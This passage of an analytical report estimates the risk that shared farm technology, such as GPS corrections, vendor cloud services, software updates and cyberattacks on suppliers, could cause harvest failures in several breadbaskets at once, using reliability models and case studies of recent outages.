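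Weak links are also hard to detect. Cooke and colleagues ran the same comparison on flood losses and noted that, with fewer than thirty years of data, they could not distinguish a correlation below 0.37 between two counties from zero. Sixty years would lower that limit only to about 0.25. Harvests in two breadbaskets could therefore have a correlation of 0.3 for a generation, and nobody could show it from those harvests alone. But testing many pairs together can reveal weaker links.

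### A rare fault that hits every region

Engineers use the beta-factor method to estimate how often a set of backups will fail together. They divide each component's failures into those that happen to it alone and those that hit the whole group at once, and call the shared fraction β. If each of n components fails with probability Q, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

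Suppose four farming regions each lose their harvest in 5% of years, independently of one another. The chance that all four fail in the same year is 0.05⁴, or 0.000625%, which is once in 160,000 years.

Now suppose that all four regions adopt a system with a 0.1% yearly chance of a fault that ruins the harvest in every one of them. All four fail if the fault occurs, or if it doesn't occur and they happen to fail separately:

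0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00000625 = 0.001006

All four regions now fail together about once in a thousand years, roughly 160 times as often as before. Each region's own chance of failure has risen only from 5% to 5.1%. The shared fault causes about 2% of the failures in any one region (so β is 0.02) but more than 99% of the joint failures of all four.

The 160-fold increase is so large partly because the starting probability is so small. If bad weather already made all four regions fail together once in a thousand years, the same fault would only double the risk. The added probability is a better guide than the multiple because it doesn't depend on the original risk.

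### Fewer failures on average, more failures together

Farmers adopt automation because it helps them, so a fair comparison should include the harvests it saves. Suppose automation halves each region's own failure rate, from 5% to 2.5%, while adding the 0.1% chance of a shared fault. The table also shows the results for two separate systems, each serving two regions and having its own 0.1% chance of a fault.

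| Yearly outcome | Before automation | One shared system | Two separate systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of regional failures | 0.200 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Two or more regions fail | 1.4% | 0.46% | 0.56% |
| Three or more regions fail | 0.048% | 0.106% | 0.016% |
| All four regions fail | 0.0006% | 0.1% | 0.0003% |

With one shared system, the average number of failures falls by 48%, and two regions fail together less often. But three or more regions fail together about twice as often, and all four are 160 times as likely to fail together as before. Making each region safer barely reduces the risk of all four failing, because nearly all of that risk comes from the shared fault.

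Automation prevents about 0.096 regional failures a year but adds about 0.001 simultaneous failures of all four regions. Whether a planner should accept this trade-off depends on how much worse it is for the regions to fail together than separately. If the harm from failures of fewer than four regions is proportional to the number that fail, the benefit and harm of automation are equal when a failure of all four is about 100 times as harmful as a failure of one, which is about 25 times as harmful as four failures in separate years.

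A planner should accept the shared system if grain stores and imports could cover a joint failure at a cost below that level, which is plausible if the four regions grow a small part of the world's food. The planner should refuse it if the regions supply most of the world's grain and reserves are low, because losing one region would raise prices, while losing all four could cause famine.

The answer also depends heavily on the fault rate. If the shared fault had a 1% chance of occurring each year, a joint failure would need to be only about ten times as harmful as a regional one to outweigh the benefit. At 0.01%, it would need to be more than 1,000 times as harmful. A new system's record is too short to show which rate is right. Even twenty years without a worldwide fault would rule out only rates above about 14% a year, at the 95% confidence level.

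Using two separate systems avoids most of the dilemma. It keeps the full reduction in average failures, and three or four regions fail together less often than before automation, though two regions fail together slightly more often. This depends on the two systems failing independently, and different brands of software may not.

Individual farmers have little reason to consider the risk of a joint failure, because their own failure rate has fallen by nearly half, while the harm from a joint failure would fall on people everywhere. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar conflict in banking. A bank can make itself safer by spreading its investments, but if many banks spread them in the same way, they become more likely to fail together.

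### Faults that reach only some farms

The beta-factor method assumes that a shared fault disables every component in a group, but most shared faults do not. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 405 common-cause events at US nuclear power plants between 1997 and 2020. Only 69 of them (17%) were complete failures of the whole group.

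The alpha-factor model allows for partial failures. Engineers calculate the share of failure events in which exactly one component failed, the share in which exactly two failed, and so on, and use each share as the probability of a failure of that size. If only 17% of the shared faults in the farming example hit all four regions, the chance of a joint failure would be about 30 times its original level instead of 160 times.

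The 17% comes mainly from equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. Software could be worse, because identical copies of a program will make the same mistake when they receive the same input, while pumps of the same design wear out at different times. Ma and colleagues' figures give some support to this concern, since a software bug is a design error. Their starting estimates of how often a failure spreads to other components are 40–80% above average for design, manufacturing or installation errors, and about 50% below average for causes inside a single component, such as wear. However, farmers run different versions and install updates on different days, which gives a vendor some chance to stop a bad update before it reaches everyone.

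Ma and colleagues also distinguish between redundant copies of a digital system failing together and one digital system disabling many other components. For the second kind, such as the loss of a satellite signal, they recommend mapping the dependencies directly instead of applying a general failure ratio. A planner needs to know which machines use the signal and what they do without it, and records of past tractor breakdowns would be little help.

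Evidence is becoming scarce even in the nuclear industry, where common-cause events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety but makes the remaining risk harder to estimate.

Real regions also differ in size. If one of eight independent regions grows 30% of the crop and the other seven grow 10% each, the world deviation rises from 3.5% to 4%, about the same as with six equal regions. A fault confined to a very large producer can therefore do more damage than one that reaches several small ones. The American loss in 1988 caused the worst world shortfall since 1961, although production in the rest of the world was about normal overall.

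### Why ordinary years reveal little about extreme ones

The correlation formula is poorly suited to rare faults, because a rare fault can make a large world shortfall much more likely while barely changing the correlation. If the eight independent regions also share a fault with a 0.1% yearly chance of removing 30% of the harvest in all of them, the correlation between any two regions rises from zero to less than 0.01, and the world deviation rises from 3.5% to 3.7%. But the chance of a world shortfall above 20% rises from less than one in a hundred million to about one in a thousand.

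Cooke and colleagues calculated how differently systems with the same correlation can behave in bad years. They compared two groups of 100 possible events, such as losses on individual farms, each with a 10% chance of happening. Every event depended on the same hidden cause, with a rank correlation of 0.5. They modelled this dependence with three different mathematical functions, called copulas. If more than 70 events happened in one group, the probability that more than 70 happened in the other was 84% with the Gumbel copula, 90% with the normal copula and 0.1% with the Frank copula.

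Under the normal copula, two individual events have no tail dependence at any correlation below 1, but large groups of events can still develop it when they share a hidden cause. Evidence that two farms seldom have extreme losses together is therefore only weak evidence that two whole regions seldom will.

Crop insurers also face the risk of many harvests failing together. *Is Government Involvement Really Necessary*, a paper on crop reinsurance, notes that yields tend to be much more strongly correlated in extreme weather than in normal years. *Land Resilience and Tail Dependence among Crop Yield Distributions* (Du, Hennessy and Feng, 2015) reports that American crop insurance rates rely on methods that assume a constant correlation. If that assumption is wrong, spreading policies across many areas gives insurers the least protection in extreme years, when they need it most.

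Estimates for wheat in India show how much the assumption about dependence between harvests can matter. In *Global breadbaskets*, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria estimated how low the combined harvest of the country's main wheat states would fall once in twenty years. The estimate is 80.5 million tonnes if the states are independent, 78.5 million if a vine copula models their dependence, and 76.1 million if they always fail together. The first two figures differ by only 2 million tonnes, but a harvest of 80.5 million tonnes or less is more than three times as likely with the vine copula as under independence. Naqvi, Gaupp and Hochrainer-Stigler (2020), in *The risk and consequences of multiple breadbasket failures*, likewise warn that ignoring tail dependence can seriously underestimate the risk of simultaneous failures.

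Distance seems to weaken these links. *Dependency of Crop Production between Global Breadbaskets*, by Gaupp, Pflug and colleagues, is the research behind IIASA's figures. It found that wheat losses in the breadbaskets of the United States, Argentina, India, China and Australia were independent of one another, even though its method could represent tail dependence. The study used yields from 1967 to 2012 and excluded Russia for lack of data. Zero is therefore a reasonable starting correlation for weather losses between these five regions, but not for losses from shared technology.

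### From a fault to a loss of grain

A probability of joint failure does not show how much food the world would lose. For a given fault, the loss is the sum over all regions of

share of world output × exposed share × fraction of work caught in its critical window × yield loss on affected farms

If a region grows 20% of the world's maize and half of that comes from farms exposed to the fault, 10% of the world's maize is exposed. If the fault delays 30% of the work on those farms past the critical window, and the delay cuts the affected crop's yield by 10%, the world loses 0.3% of its maize (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1).

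The *share of world output* is the easiest factor to measure. Governments publish harvest statistics, and crop maps can divide them by state or province. The share should be calculated separately for each crop, because the same fault may occur when maize is being planted but wheat needs no work.

The *exposed share* is harder to estimate. Sales figures and dealer surveys show who owns a technology, but many owners could work without it for a week. A better survey would ask farmers what they would do if the system stopped tomorrow and weight their answers by output, because large farms automate more. Vendors' records of past outages could show how many machines stopped and how many kept working more slowly.

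The *fraction of work caught in its critical window* depends on the date and length of the fault, the weather and the speed of the fallback. It should include only work that farmers cannot finish in time after the repair. Crop calendars give a first estimate. In October, farmers in the United States, China and India sow winter wheat while Australian farmers begin their harvest, so a fault could interrupt work in four of the five wheat breadbaskets that Gaupp and colleagues studied. In February, farmers are not sowing or harvesting wheat in any of the five. Weekly reports of planting progress and the work logs of individual machines would give a more precise estimate.

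*Yield loss on affected farms* is the loss on the land where the work was late or wrong. Agronomists can measure how much late planting reduces yield by sowing the same variety in neighbouring plots on different dates. After an outage, they could compare yields on farms that lost the system with yields on similar farms nearby that used another one. A fault that makes machines do the wrong thing, such as applying too much herbicide, needs separate trials because it may reduce yields much more than a delay would.

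Errors in these factors multiply together. If each of the last three could be half or twice its best estimate, the true loss could be anywhere from an eighth to eight times the calculated figure.

The factors also affect one another. A farmer whose planter breaks down in an ordinary year can hire a contractor or borrow a neighbour's machine, so studies of single breakdowns will find small losses. When half the farms in a district lose the same system in the same week, there may be no contractor or spare machine available. The loss on each affected farm then grows with the exposed share.

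The loss calculation also shows that the four-region example overstated the risk by treating every shared fault as a harvest failure. The maize region above loses only 1.5% of its crop, far less than the 10% that researchers often use to define a major shock. With half the region's output exposed, a fault could cause a 10% loss if, for example, it disrupted 40% of the exposed work and halved the yield on the affected land. Many faults that reach several breadbaskets would therefore not cause a multiple breadbasket failure, though they could worsen one that bad weather had begun.

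## Outages of satellite signals, networks and vendor services

An outage reduces the harvest only if it makes farm work late or inaccurate. The two best-documented outages came from a solar storm over the American Midwest in 2024 and a satellite failure over Australia in 2023, and both happened while farmers were planting.

### What late planting costs

Agronomists in Illinois planted maize on different dates in 43 trials between 2007 and 2024. Maize planted by the end of April usually yielded most, according to farmdoc, the University of Illinois's farm advice website. Planting on 15 May reduced the yield by about 7%, on 31 May by about 12%, and on 8 June by about 21%. Purdue Extension, Purdue University's advisory service in neighbouring Indiana, estimates that yield falls by about 0.3% for each day of delay in early May and about 1% a day from the middle of the month.

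Late planting reduces a whole state's yield by less than these trials suggest, because its farmers are never all late at once. farmdoc daily (2022) estimates that planting another 10% of Illinois maize late lowers the state's average yield by 1.3 bushels an acre, or less than 1%. In 2019, a very late year, farmers planted 74% of the crop late, which lowered the average yield by an estimated 7.3 bushels an acre, or about 4%. An outage would have to delay planting more than that to reduce the state's yield by a larger share. Summer weather also affects yields more than planting date, which accounts for only 13% of the yearly variation in statewide yields, according to Purdue Extension.

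### The solar storm of May 2024

The strongest geomagnetic storm in twenty years began on 10 May 2024. Several clouds of charged material from the Sun disturbed the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere that satellite signals pass through. Griffin, Knipp and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* that the electron content above parts of the Midwest rose more than sixfold. Signals that cross a disturbed ionosphere arrive late or flicker, so receivers miscalculate their position or lose it.

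Farmers in North Dakota reported the first failures at about three in the afternoon, and reports from states further south followed. The worst disruption lasted about four hours, and some effects lingered over the next two days. Some farmers told researchers their tractors had veered 10 to 20 metres off course, according to the US National Science Foundation's *Space weather impacts on GPS extend to polar regions*.

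How much a farm lost depended heavily on its equipment. Corrections sent by radio from a single base station seem to have failed more often than those from a network of stations. A single station can correct only for the atmosphere above it, and during the storm the atmosphere varied sharply from place to place. John Deere's *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm* reports that the company's two older models were affected most, while its newest receiver, which tracks about 40 satellites and discards disturbed signals, kept its accuracy. Deere sells the newest receiver, so it has an interest in that comparison.

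Many farmers could steer by hand and keep planting, though their rows were crooked and they had no automatic row shut-off. Farmers whose planters had mechanical row markers, arms that scratch a line for the driver to follow on the next pass, noticed no difference. But a farmer quoted by Agriculture Dive could not continue because the planter had to follow strips of tilled soil to within an inch. Minnesota grower Michelle O'Connor, interviewed for MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars*, has a John Deere with no switch for planting manually.

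Reports from the time differ on how widespread the stoppage was. A Nebraska farmer quoted in 404 Media's *Solar storm knocks out tractor GPS systems during peak planting season* said all the tractors were shut down at the ends of the field. A farm-lending executive quoted in AgWeb's *Solar Storms Knocked Connected Machines Offline* had heard only of scattered delays.

The outage came at a bad time for US maize farmers. They had planted 27% of the crop by 28 April, five percentage points more than usual (Irwin, 2024, *Further Evidence on the Impact of Late Planting*). Rain then slowed them, and by 12 May they had planted 49%, compared with 60% a year earlier. Many farms therefore had no spare days to make up lost hours.

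### How much maize the storm cost

The first widely quoted estimate of US farms' losses from the spring 2024 solar storm was $500 million in profit. It came from Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University. *This spring's solar storm could cost American farms $500 million* (Castillo, 2024) reported it within six weeks of the storm. The article also gives a loss of about $1 an acre on affected farms, which is too low to produce that total. At that rate, even the entire US maize area would have lost only about $91 million.

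Griffin and colleagues later published a full calculation for maize in twelve Midwestern states:

bushels lost per acre × acres planted per hour × hours of outage × number of affected farms

In an Illinois example, a planter 16 rows wide covers 21.2 acres an hour, so a four-hour signal outage leaves 84.8 acres unplanted. The farm resumes planting when the signal returns, but at the end of the planting season it still has 84.8 acres to plant. If it plants those acres three weeks late, they yield 74% of their potential instead of 98%. On land that normally yields 203 bushels an acre, the farm loses about 4,100 bushels, worth $16,500 at $4 a bushel.

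About 158,000 farms in the twelve states use satellite guidance. Nobody knows how many of them had a vulnerable correction signal, so Griffin and colleagues tried 25% and 75%, along with two planter widths and planting delays of one, two and three weeks. Their twelve loss estimates range from 17.4 million to 424 million bushels, or $70 million to $1.7 billion. Only two exceed $1 billion, and both assume that 75% of guided farms were vulnerable and planted three weeks late. A conference summary by Griffin (2025) gives a lower range of $53 million to $1.29 billion.

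The largest total is too high, because it implies that 118,735 farms would have planted about 10 million acres in four hours. Griffin and colleagues' tables show planting in the twelve states advancing from an average of 32% to 45% over that entire week, which is also about 10 million acres. The calculation assumes that every affected farm had a large planter sowing maize at full speed when the signal failed, but some farmers had wet fields, some were planting soybeans and some had finished.

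The national pace of planting gives a more realistic upper limit. US farmers need at least 14 suitable days to plant the maize crop, according to a farmdoc daily article reprinted by Agri Marketing, so they can plant at most about 6.5 million acres a day. If 72% of the land had guidance and three-quarters of those systems failed for four hours of a twelve-hour working day, the storm delayed planting on about 1.2 million acres. With the largest yield penalty in the study, the loss would be about 50 million bushels.

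The table compares these figures with the 2024 harvest. The world grew about 1.23 billion tonnes of maize that year and about 2.9 billion tonnes of cereals.

| Estimate | Bushels | Tonnes | Share of US maize | Share of world maize | Share of world cereals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin and colleagues, lowest | 17.4 million | 0.4 million | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Ceiling from planting pace | 50 million | 1.3 million | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
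| Griffin and colleagues, highest | 424 million | 10.8 million | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Even the ceiling of 50 million bushels may be too high. It uses the harshest penalty, a loss of 24 percentage points for a three-week delay, which allows for farms running short of time at harvest. Illinois planting trials cited in the same study suggest a loss of about 10 points, which would lower the ceiling to about 21 million bushels.

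American farmers went on to harvest 14.9 billion bushels, with a record average yield of 179.3 bushels an acre, according to USDA (2025). The yield might still have been higher without the storm. Adding back 424 million bushels would raise the average to about 184 bushels an acre, which farmers exceeded in 2025. But a loss of this size would be hard to detect in national statistics. DTN's *USDA Reports Summary* (2025) notes that the government lowered its estimate of the same crop by 276 million bushels in a single revision.

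A storm this strong will probably not hit maize planting often. The US weather service expects about four days of extreme geomagnetic storms in each eleven-year solar cycle. Griffin and colleagues suggest that planting and harvest could be at greater risk because storms are more frequent around the equinoxes. However, in their records since 1932, 27 of 356 severe storm days (7.6%) fell in the four busiest weeks of maize planting, almost exactly the share expected by chance. If the same share applies to extreme storms, an extreme storm day would fall in those four weeks about once in 36 years.

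Storms in other months could still disrupt work on other crops. Crowe (2026) reports in *A Severe Geomagnetic Storm's Extensive Disruption of GPS* that a storm in November 2025 caused GPS errors of more than 10 metres in normally calm mid-latitude regions.

### The Inmarsat failure of April 2023

The Australian outage had a much narrower cause. At 7.14 am Sydney time on 17 April 2023, the communications satellite I-4 F1 lost part of its power and automatically suspended its services. The British company Inmarsat had launched it in 2005 with a design life of 13 years. GPS still worked normally, but farm machines across Australia and New Zealand lost their correction signal.

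*Australia's farmers call for backup plan after GPS tractor-steering system fails* (Middleton) reports that machines from Ag Leader, Case, John Deere and Trimble all lost the satellite signal. These companies compete and sell their GPS corrections under different names, but they all relied on the same satellite, which stays in a fixed position above the region. In areas with poor mobile coverage, such a satellite is the practical way to send corrections to tractors. A farmer who had bought two of these brands to spread the risk would have lost guidance on both.

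Reported lengths of the outage range from 12 hours to five days, partly because services returned at different times. Inmarsat moved maritime safety messages to another satellite and then restored aviation services (iTnews, *Inmarsat working to recover from satellite outage*). One of Deere's correction services returned after about two days (DC Newsroom, *Full-service outage on Inmarsat satellite affecting Asia-Pacific region*, 2023). SouthPAN, a public correction service run by the Australian and New Zealand governments, returned on the Friday. It failed again for less than a day in May, when I-4 F1 was still its only satellite (Spatial Source, *SouthPAN service has been restored*, 2023).

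The known losses are small and come from individual farms. The Daily Advertiser's *Farmer confidence shaken in tech after satellite outage* reports that Justin Everitt, who farms 2,500 acres in New South Wales, lost 48 hours of canola sowing and had to find other work for his staff. Another farmer in the article was relieved that the main sowing season had not begun. In Stock Journal's *Wake up call in GPS outage*, a South Australian grower estimates that spraying without guidance can waste 5–10% of the chemical through overlap, while a Queensland farm leader says the outage had relatively little effect in his area. The Scottish Farmer reports that some farmers switched to a free but less accurate signal.

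Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the grain lost, and the loss cannot be estimated from harvest figures. Australia's wheat crop fell by more than a third that season, but the previous crop had been a record and the weather turned dry. The effect of a two-day delay before the peak of sowing would be too small to detect in a fall that large.

Farmers can also lose a correction signal through routine maintenance. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which runs the free WAAS signal mainly for aircraft, took one WAAS satellite out of service from 13 May to 7 June 2024. The University of Delaware's *WAAS Satellite GPS Corrections* advised farmers to switch their receivers to another satellite by the end of April. Anyone who missed the notice would have lost the signal during planting, three days after the solar storm began.

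### Cloud outages and faulty updates

A modern farm machine does most of its work without contacting the vendor, because its own computers steer it, control the planting rate and recognise weeds. The network connection mainly moves information between machines, the farm office and the vendor, so losing it has different effects from losing satellite positioning. The table shows the usual effects, though they vary between machine models.

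| Function | Without satellite positioning | Without the vendor's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand | Works | Works |
| Automatic steering | Stops | Works if the correction comes another way |
| Automatic row and nozzle shut-off | Stops | Works |
| Variable rates from a map already loaded | Stops, but the driver can set one rate | Works |
| Sending new maps or sharing finished work | Records lack locations | Stops |
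| Remote repair and software updates | Works | Stops |
| Remote supervision of driverless machines | Usually stops | Usually stops |

John Deere's *No Signal?* describes a spraying crew that returns to an unfinished field with a different machine and needs the record of where the first one stopped. If the connection drops, the crew drives three or four miles to reload the data, which wastes time, but the machines can still spray.

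Farm platforms also depend on larger networks. Starlink, the satellite internet service that Deere uses to connect machines in remote areas, failed worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025 because of a software fault. On 20 October 2025, during the US maize harvest, a fault in an Amazon data centre region in Virginia disrupted online services for about 15 hours. American farmers still harvested more than 17 billion bushels of maize that year, with a record yield of 186.5 bushels an acre (Wells 2026). Ripe maize can wait a day, so that harvest is only weak evidence of how an outage would affect planting. There is little public record of outages of the farm platforms themselves, because the news seldom covers a farmer losing access to a yield map for an afternoon.

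A faulty update could do more damage than a lost connection, because it can disable the machine itself. The best evidence of how fast this can happen comes from outside farming. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective file to computers running Microsoft Windows. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Some customers had set their computers to install new versions of the software late as a precaution, but the setting did not cover this type of file.

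Recovery took far longer than the spread. Many computers crashed again each time they started, so they could not download the fix, and technicians had to delete the file on each one. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of the affected systems were back online after six days. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Tractors would probably take longer to repair than office computers, because they stand in fields far from the nearest technician. If a bad update disabled a tenth of Deere's 1.2 million connected machines, and 5,000 technicians could each repair six a day, the repairs would take four days. Most farms could absorb that delay in a good spring. If the update disabled every machine, the repairs would take 40 days, and many farmers would miss planting. CrowdStrike's failure suggests that a bad update could spread rapidly, but many tractors are switched off on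 any given day and would not receive an update withdrawn as quickly as CrowdStrike's was.

### When a vendor withdraws

A vendor can also stop serving a country or go out of business. Deere suspended machine shipments to Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and other Western makers also reduced their business there. Russian farmers still harvested a record wheat crop that summer, because they already had their machines, and shortages of parts and new equipment take years to reduce a harvest. In December 2025 US regulators stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, but farmers could keep flying those they owned.

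Switching off existing machines would be much more serious. Dealers can do this remotely. An article reproduced in *Farmers ‘crippled’ ... as GPS-guided tractors grind to a halt* (Clarke, 2023) mentions that they locked tractors stolen from Ukraine in 2022. A government could stop much of the work in one breadbasket by ordering a vendor to lock every machine in an enemy country, though breadbaskets elsewhere would keep working.

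Bankruptcy would usually give farmers more warning. The failed company's machines would keep their offline functions, and an administrator would have good reason to keep the servers running while seeking a buyer. Farms with driverless machines that cannot work without the company's remote service would be most at risk.

### Longer outages and the loss of manual skills

The outages so far have been short, and farmers recovered some of the lost time. Maize planting in the Midwest had caught up with its long-term average by 26 May 2024, two weeks after the storm. Many other breadbaskets also escaped disruption because they plant and harvest at different times. In an outage of several weeks, the loss would depend much more on how many farmers could work by hand.

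A week-long failure of satellite positioning in mid-May would slow maize planting on US farms that use guidance. Drivers steering by eye overlap their passes by about 10%, according to Griffin, so they would plant about 10% more slowly. This scenario assumes that half of US maize is still unplanted, that guidance is in use on 72% of the land, and that each day of delay reduces the yield by 1%. The United States grows just under a third of the world's maize.

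| Guided farms that keep planting by hand | Loss of US maize | Loss of world maize |
|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Half | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| None | 2.5% | 0.8% |

O'Connor and colleagues estimated in 2019 that losing satellite positioning for thirty days during maize planting would cost American farmers $8.5 billion, about 12% of the value of the 2023 crop. If the tonnage fell by the same proportion, the world would lose 3–4% of its maize, and the same fault might also delay wheat sowing in Canada and Australia. The loss is about five times as large when no farmers can plant by hand as when nearly all can, and a longer outage would widen the gap.

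There is good reason to doubt that nine in ten could continue. Automatic steering has been common for long enough that some drivers have never worked without it. The UK government's *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2023) warns that the skills and equipment for older methods of navigation have declined or disappeared across the economy. It estimates that a seven-day outage would cost British farming £224 million, more than 40% of what satellite positioning is worth to farmers in a year. The two figures use different baselines, but they support Griffin and colleagues' argument that a farm that loses guidance does not return to its old efficiency, because it has since bought wider machines and planned its work around them.

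Farmers could probably recover the skill of steering more easily than they could replace old equipment. A driver who has never planted by eye can still learn to produce usable, if crooked, rows, and even poor rows are better than an unplanted field. But guidance allowed manufacturers to build planters up to 120 feet wide without row markers, and a driver at the centre of one cannot easily judge where the last pass ended. A farmer who has sold an older planter would struggle to find a replacement in time, and skill would not help an owner whose machine has no manual setting.

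## Cyberattacks on farm machinery and its suppliers

An attacker can choose which week to strike and prepare to stop several suppliers on the same day, so a deliberate attack could do more harm than the accidental outages of 2023 and 2024. So far, attackers have mostly hit companies that process, store and sell food, and no attack is known to have measurably reduced a country's harvest.

### What attackers have hit so far

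Most of the serious attacks on food companies use ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. On 30 May 2021 a criminal group attacked JBS, the world's largest meat processor, whose plants produce nearly a quarter of US beef, according to D'Agostino (2022). JBS closed nine American plants for several days and paid a ransom of $11 million, but lost less than one day's production. Kulkarni, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Food and Agriculture Sector*, also blame the attack for a 25% rise in meat prices, but that rise seems far too large to have come from so small a loss of production.

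That September, as the maize harvest was starting, another group attacked NEW Cooperative, a farm services business with 60 sites in Iowa and more than 8,000 members. The attackers demanded $5.9 million, and the co-operative took its systems offline, including its soil-mapping software for farmers. A press report at the time mentioned a threat to software controlling 40% of US grain production. Whatever the true figure, the crop had already grown, and American farmers harvested what was then a record maize yield.

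Attackers hit five more grain companies between 15 September and 6 October. One of them, Crystal Valley in Minnesota, could not mix fertiliser or complete orders for livestock feed.

Kulkarni and colleagues collected the publicly documented incidents from July 2011 to April 2023 and grouped them by victim into 30 entries, 17 of which involved ransomware. The table sorts the entries by where the attacks hit.

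| Victim | Entries | Disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Food and drink makers | 10 | From one day at Dole to about two months of supply problems at KP Snacks |
| Shops, restaurants and food delivery | 7 | Mostly stolen card or customer data |
| Farm suppliers and grain co-operatives | 7 | Interrupted orders, fertiliser mixing and feed supply |
| Storage and distribution | 2 | A week without incoming deliveries at the cold-storage company Americold |
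| Farms and irrigation | 2 | One day for the irrigation system, unknown for the farm |
| Others | 2 | A few hours for a ministry's website |

Only two of the 30 entries mainly concern work in the fields. An attack in January 2021 temporarily shut down an unnamed American farm, which lost $9 million, and another in April 2023 stopped irrigation controllers in Israel's Jordan Valley. The true number is probably higher, because victims often keep attacks secret and attacks on small farms seldom make the news.

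Attacks have become more frequent since the survey ended. The Food and Ag-ISAC, an industry group that shares security information, counted 265 ransomware attacks on the sector in 2025, up 29% from 206 in 2024 (Johnson, 2026, *Food and ag sector weathers more ransomware attacks*). Attacks on all critical sectors rose by 82%, so food's share fell from 5.9% to 4.2%. Part of the overall rise came from better tracking.

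The largest attacks have still hit companies between the farm and the shop. In June 2025 an attack disrupted deliveries by United Natural Foods, a big American grocery distributor, for about three weeks, and the company estimated that it lost $350–400 million in sales. In September an attack forced Asahi, Japan's largest brewer, to process orders by hand. In July 2026 Coca-Cola suspended American production at its dairy business, Fairlife, after a ransomware attack (Jones, 2026, *Ransomware attack forces Coca-Cola to suspend US production at dairy unit*).

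On 12 October 2026, hackers took control of refrigerators in about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets and heated them to as much as 50°C for about six hours. One chain lost tens of millions of euros in a day, according to ABC News' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). The sabotage also caused at least 15 fires and hit a slaughterhouse and several co-operative food plants (Martin, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*). A second wave in early November reached businesses in at least 11 European countries.

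### Why suppliers matter more than single farms

An attacker who destroyed the whole crop on a 2,000-hectare American maize farm would remove about 0.002% of the world's maize. Removing 1% would require destroying the crop on more than 500 such farms. An attacker could reach that many farms much more easily through a supplier whose systems connect to thousands of customers. In July 2021, criminals exploited a product of the software company Kaseya to reach about 1,500 businesses, including an American bakery that closed for about a week.

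A machine maker has similar remote access to its machines, and an incident in the war in Ukraine showed that such access can be used to disable them. In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. They moved some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the combine harvesters would not start because somebody had locked them remotely. The account comes from a single unnamed contact of CNN's reporters (Fylyppov and Lister, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*).

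The trade publication Farm Equipment credits the dealer with locking the machines, while Precision Farming Dealer credits the manufacturer. If only the manufacturer can lock machines, an attacker would have to break into one well-guarded system, but could then affect every connected machine. If dealers can lock them too, an attacker could target many more accounts, though each might control only the machines in one district.

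The incident proves that a company can disable chosen machines remotely, but not that an outsider could gain that power or that the vendor's systems would accept a command to lock a million machines at once. The lock may not have been permanent, since CNN's contact said the thieves had found consultants who were trying to bypass it.

Known attacks on farm machinery makers have fallen well short of causing a global harvest failure. Ransomware at AGCO, one of Deere's main competitors, disrupted some of its factories in May 2022 but is not known to have affected tractors in the field. A researcher who uses the name Sick Codes found flaws in Deere's websites and apps that could have exposed customers' details, and later showed that a person could take control of the computer in several tractor models. Deere's security chief replied that the reported weaknesses posed no threat to customers or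 their machines.

Attackers can also reach many sites without breaking into a supplier if the sites share a weakness. French investigators traced the October refrigerator attacks to outdated control units from Danfoss and Copeland (ABC News, *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*, 2026). Danfoss said most of its affected units were older products that no longer received security updates. Farm machinery could develop the same problem, because a tractor may work for decades after its maker stops updating its electronics.

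### What it would take to reduce a world harvest

To reduce a world harvest noticeably, an attack would have to reach several large vendors, or a system they share, during a critical period. The damage would also have to last longer than farmers could wait, and they would have to lack an adequate fallback.

A hypothetical example shows why one vendor is probably not enough. Suppose several breadbaskets that plant in the same weeks grow 45% of the world's maize, and one vendor's machines plant 40% of that. An attack delays half of this work past the critical window, and the delay lowers the yield by 10%. The world then loses 0.9% of its maize:

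0.45 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.009

If the attack also stopped the vendor's main competitors, so that it affected 80% of the planting, the loss would be 1.8%. For the loss to reach 5%, the attack would have to destroy about 28% of the yield on the affected fields. That might happen if many farmers could not plant at all, but a short delay would reduce yields by much less.

No known attack on food or farming has had worldwide reach. The refrigerator attack affected 7% of French supermarkets, but the later attacks spread widely across Europe through equipment from only two suppliers. The closest precedent for a worldwide attack is NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017. It disabled 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops at the snack maker Mondelez, which took weeks to recover and lost about $180 million.

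Attackers have come closest to meeting the timing condition. They hit six grain companies within about three weeks during the 2021 harvest, and another in March 2022, at the start of spring planting. The FBI warned the following month that criminals were timing attacks to these seasons because delay makes victims more willing to pay. It would still be hard to disrupt every major grain region at once, because regions plant and harvest at different times, and vendors would be watching for a second attack a few months later.

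Many food companies resumed the affected work within a week, but Mondelez and KP Snacks had problems for weeks, which is long enough for a farmer to miss a planting window. Repairing every connected Deere machine after a faulty update could take 40 days, and it would take longer if an attack had also damaged Deere's repair systems.

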